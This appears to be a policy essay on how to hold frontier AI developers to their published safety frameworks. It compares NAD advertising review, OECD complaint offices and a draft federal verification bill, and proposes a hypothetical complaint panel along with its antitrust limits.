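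While that suit was pending, AT&T brought a new complaint against T-Mobile. MediaPost's *T-Mobile Refuses To Participate In NAD Proceeding* reports that T-Mobile declined to take part because it feared for the confidentiality of anything it handed over. NAD referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general. In December NAD retracted its demand and AT&T dropped the suit, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. The dispute over whether the rules bound AT&T had been enough to drive away T-Mobile, which said it supported the system. AI developers would have more sensitive files to protect than a phone company.

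### National contact points

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, the environment and consumer protection. More than 50 governments, including the United States, have agreed to promote them, and each must maintain an office called a national contact point. Since 2000 these offices have heard complaints that companies have not followed the Guidelines.

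A trade union, campaign group, community or individual with an interest in the matter can complain, even without the kind of injury a US court requires. The contact point first decides whether the issue is substantiated and linked to the company's activities. If so, it offers mediation, which the company can refuse. The process ends with a public statement that describes the complaint, records any agreement and may make recommendations. Some contact points, including Britain's, also say whether the company followed the Guidelines, but the American one has limited itself to mediation.

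Few complainants have obtained a remedy. In *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), the campaign network OECD Watch examined 250 complaints that communities, individuals and campaign groups had filed since 2000, and found that 14% had led to some beneficial result and only 1% had directly improved conditions for the victims. The OECD's own review was more favourable. Of the complaints that contact points accepted between 2011 and 2015, about half ended in an agreement and about 36% led the company to change a policy. The results differ partly because the OECD's percentages leave out complaints that the contact points rejected. In both studies, companies seem more likely to rewrite a policy than to compensate anyone. This is less of a drawback for safety frameworks, because complainants often want a better policy.

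The closest precedent in technology is a 2013 complaint against Gamma International, which sold surveillance software. Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Bahrain had used the software against activists. The contact point criticised the company's approach to human rights but could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. It had no power to demand the company's records.

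Nobody appears to have filed a complaint with a contact point about a frontier developer's safety framework. The Guidelines would give such a complaint an unusual advantage, because governments write them and the company cannot amend them. A 2023 revision also extended them to harm linked to the development and use of technology. But the Guidelines contain no danger thresholds for AI models, so a complainant would have to argue from general duties of care.

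### What the soft-law reformers propose

Most AI soft law has no complaint procedure. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant led the Arizona State University survey of 634 programmes, published in 2021 as *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Only about 31% of the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure overstates accountability because it includes internal arrangements such as a company's own ethics committee, though it could also miss mechanisms that organisations kept private.

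In an earlier article, *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston and Adam Thierer argue that technology now changes faster than agencies can make rules, and that agencies were already steering fields such as driverless cars through guidance, workshops and negotiated best practices. Their argument explains why reformers seldom want to replace soft law with rules. On this view, reformers should make informal governance more legitimate while keeping its speed. The argument still describes AI policy well, although California has since shown that a legislature can write a statute around companies' own frameworks.

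In *Soft Law 2.0* (2023), Marchant and Gutierrez look for ways to enforce soft law outside government. An insurer could require policyholders to follow a code, a research funder could make compliance a condition of a grant, and a business could write the code into its contracts with suppliers. Certification and laws against deception could also help. These methods suit promises that customers or insurers care about, but they are weaker for catastrophic risk because the losses might exceed what an insurer would cover and would fall mostly on people who have no contract with the company.

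BBB National Programs, NAD's parent organisation, has argued for extending its own model to AI. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes letting the government look at an AI model from accountability, which usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organisation would presumably like to do some of this work itself, but the distinction is sound. The White House's secret framework provides for review but gives the public no way to tell whether a developer met any standard.

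### Independent verification in the draft federal bill

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a June discussion draft from members of Congress, would make outside verification compulsory. It would require large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, much as California does. Within a year, and every six months after that, each developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

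The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check goes beyond California's law, under which a weak framework can be lawful. The draft's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would have to judge this without an agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

The draft settles several questions that the White House accord leaves to the companies and their auditors:

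- **Access.** The developer must provide unredacted records and reasonable access to staff and systems. The verifier's report must describe any important limit on what it saw.
- **Reporting.** The report goes to the Center. The developer has 30 days after the audit to submit its own account of the findings and its response.
- **New dangers.** If a verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the Center within seven days.
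- **Penalties.** A developer that refuses access or fails to hire a verifier could pay up to $1 million for each day the violation continues.

The draft allows fines for a developer that breaks its framework, but sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's advice that the framework is inadequate. The Center would know about the disagreement and could recommend new legislation.

The public would learn less, because the draft exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act and provides only for redacted summaries of findings across the industry. Anyone could report a safety incident confidentially, but the Center must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. However, the draft's definition of an incident is broader than California's and includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

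The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Most of this system would expire after three years, and because the first audit would be due a year after enactment, there would be time for only four or five rounds of audits.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises two objections to a similar proposal from OpenAI, and both apply to the draft. The first is that the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. The draft requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which will be awkward for a firm whose income comes from auditing it. The second is that few organisations are qualified to do this work. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for the government to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Khan suggests that government staff could examine them directly,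 perhaps sooner and with more independence. This is a strong argument for having government staff conduct the audits, but it doesn't address how an outsider could prompt one.

### A hypothetical complaint procedure

Suppose the leading developers and several nonprofits set up a Frontier Commitments Panel to hear complaints about published safety frameworks. Developers join by signing a contract that binds them to the panel's rules. The panel decides whether a developer followed its own framework and whether it gave adequate reasons for any changes to it, but not how safe a model should be.

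1. **Filing.** Anyone may complain without showing an injury. Individuals and nonprofits pay nothing, and rival developers pay a fee. The complaint must quote a passage, identify a model or an amendment, and offer some evidence, such as a published test result.
2. **Screening.** Within 10 business days the panel accepts the complaint or publishes its reasons for rejecting it.
3. **Disclosure and reasons.** The developer has 20 business days to send the panel the relevant test results, decision memos and audit findings, unredacted. It must also give the complainant a written explanation and a summary of whatever it withholds. If it plans to release the model sooner, it has five business days.
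4. **Decision.** The complainant has 10 business days to reply, and the panel has 20 to decide. It can find that the developer kept the commitment, broke it, changed it without adequate reasons, or worded it too vaguely for anyone to check.
5. **Publication.** The panel publishes the complaint, the developer's reasons and its own decision, with an explanation of any redactions. The developer then has five business days to say whether it will follow the panel's recommendations.
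6. **Referral.** If the developer refuses to answer or comply, the panel sends the file to California's Attorney General. It sends a copy to the FTC if the developer made the disputed statement to customers.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this might work. In February 2026 The Midas Project could have quoted the passage on safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk and attached OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI would have had to produce documents showing whether its framework had always required long-range autonomy as well. The panel might have found the passage ambiguous and recommended clearer wording. The process would have taken at most 13 weeks. As it is, no public body appears to have said which reading was right.

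An employee would take a risk by reporting to the panel, because California protects certain disclosures to the Attorney General and to managers, but not to a private body. A worried employee would be safer going to the Attorney General first.

### Would it survive contact with the companies?

If developers capture the panel, they will most likely do it through its budget. If five companies paid equal shares, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the money. A levy paid several years in advance would weaken that threat. The panel should also have more independent members than an advertising appeal panel, where industry can hold four of the five seats because advertisers want to catch each other's false claims. AI developers may share an interest in lenient rulings, so a majority of the AI panel's members should have no financial ties to any of them.

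Cost is a bigger problem for the panel than for the companies. Complaints would come from anyone who distrusts AI, and most might be about the same few models. The panel could combine similar complaints and reject those that only object to a threshold. It would still need people who understand frontier models, and Khan notes that even a federal centre with a budget of about $100 million a year would struggle to compete with industry pay.

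NAD already has a workable rule for trade secrets. The advertiser shows NAD everything, but removes confidential parts from the complainant's copy and replaces them with a detailed summary. Test results on weapons or cyberattacks would need more protection, so reviewers might have to read them on the developer's premises. Khan proposes having someone decide disputes over redactions, and the panel could appoint a referee to do this. The signed contract is meant to keep developers from disputing whether they had agreed to the rules, as AT&T did. The panel could not show classified material to a complainant, and the public would have to accept some findings without seeing the evidence.

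Antitrust law limits what the panel could do to a developer that loses. Competitors who jointly punish a rival may be running an illegal boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange broke antitrust law by telling its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas broker without giving the broker a hearing. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held the society liable for a letter that suggested a competitor's safety device was dangerous. A manufacturer's employee had used a position on a standards committee to help produce the letter. The panel should therefore keep developers' staff out of decisions, give every company a hearing, and stop at recommendations, publication and referral. It should not fine anyone or organise the other developers to withhold chips, data or customers. An agreement among all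 the developers to delay their models would be even riskier unless Congress authorised it.

Some developers would not join, but the panel could still assess their frameworks using public evidence and publish the result, as the British contact point did in 2009 when the mining company Vedanta would not engage with a complaint about its plans in India. Without internal records, the panel could say much less about whether a developer had kept its word. Customers and insurers could make membership a condition of doing business, as Marchant and Gutierrez suggest for other codes. A member that wanted to leave should have to give a year's notice and answer any complaint about a model it had already released.

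The Attorney General could act on only some of these files. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework or failing to publish reasons for a material change, but not for publishing poor reasons or wording a promise too loosely to test. In the last two cases, the panel's published finding would be the only consequence, unless the legislature gave it more weight.
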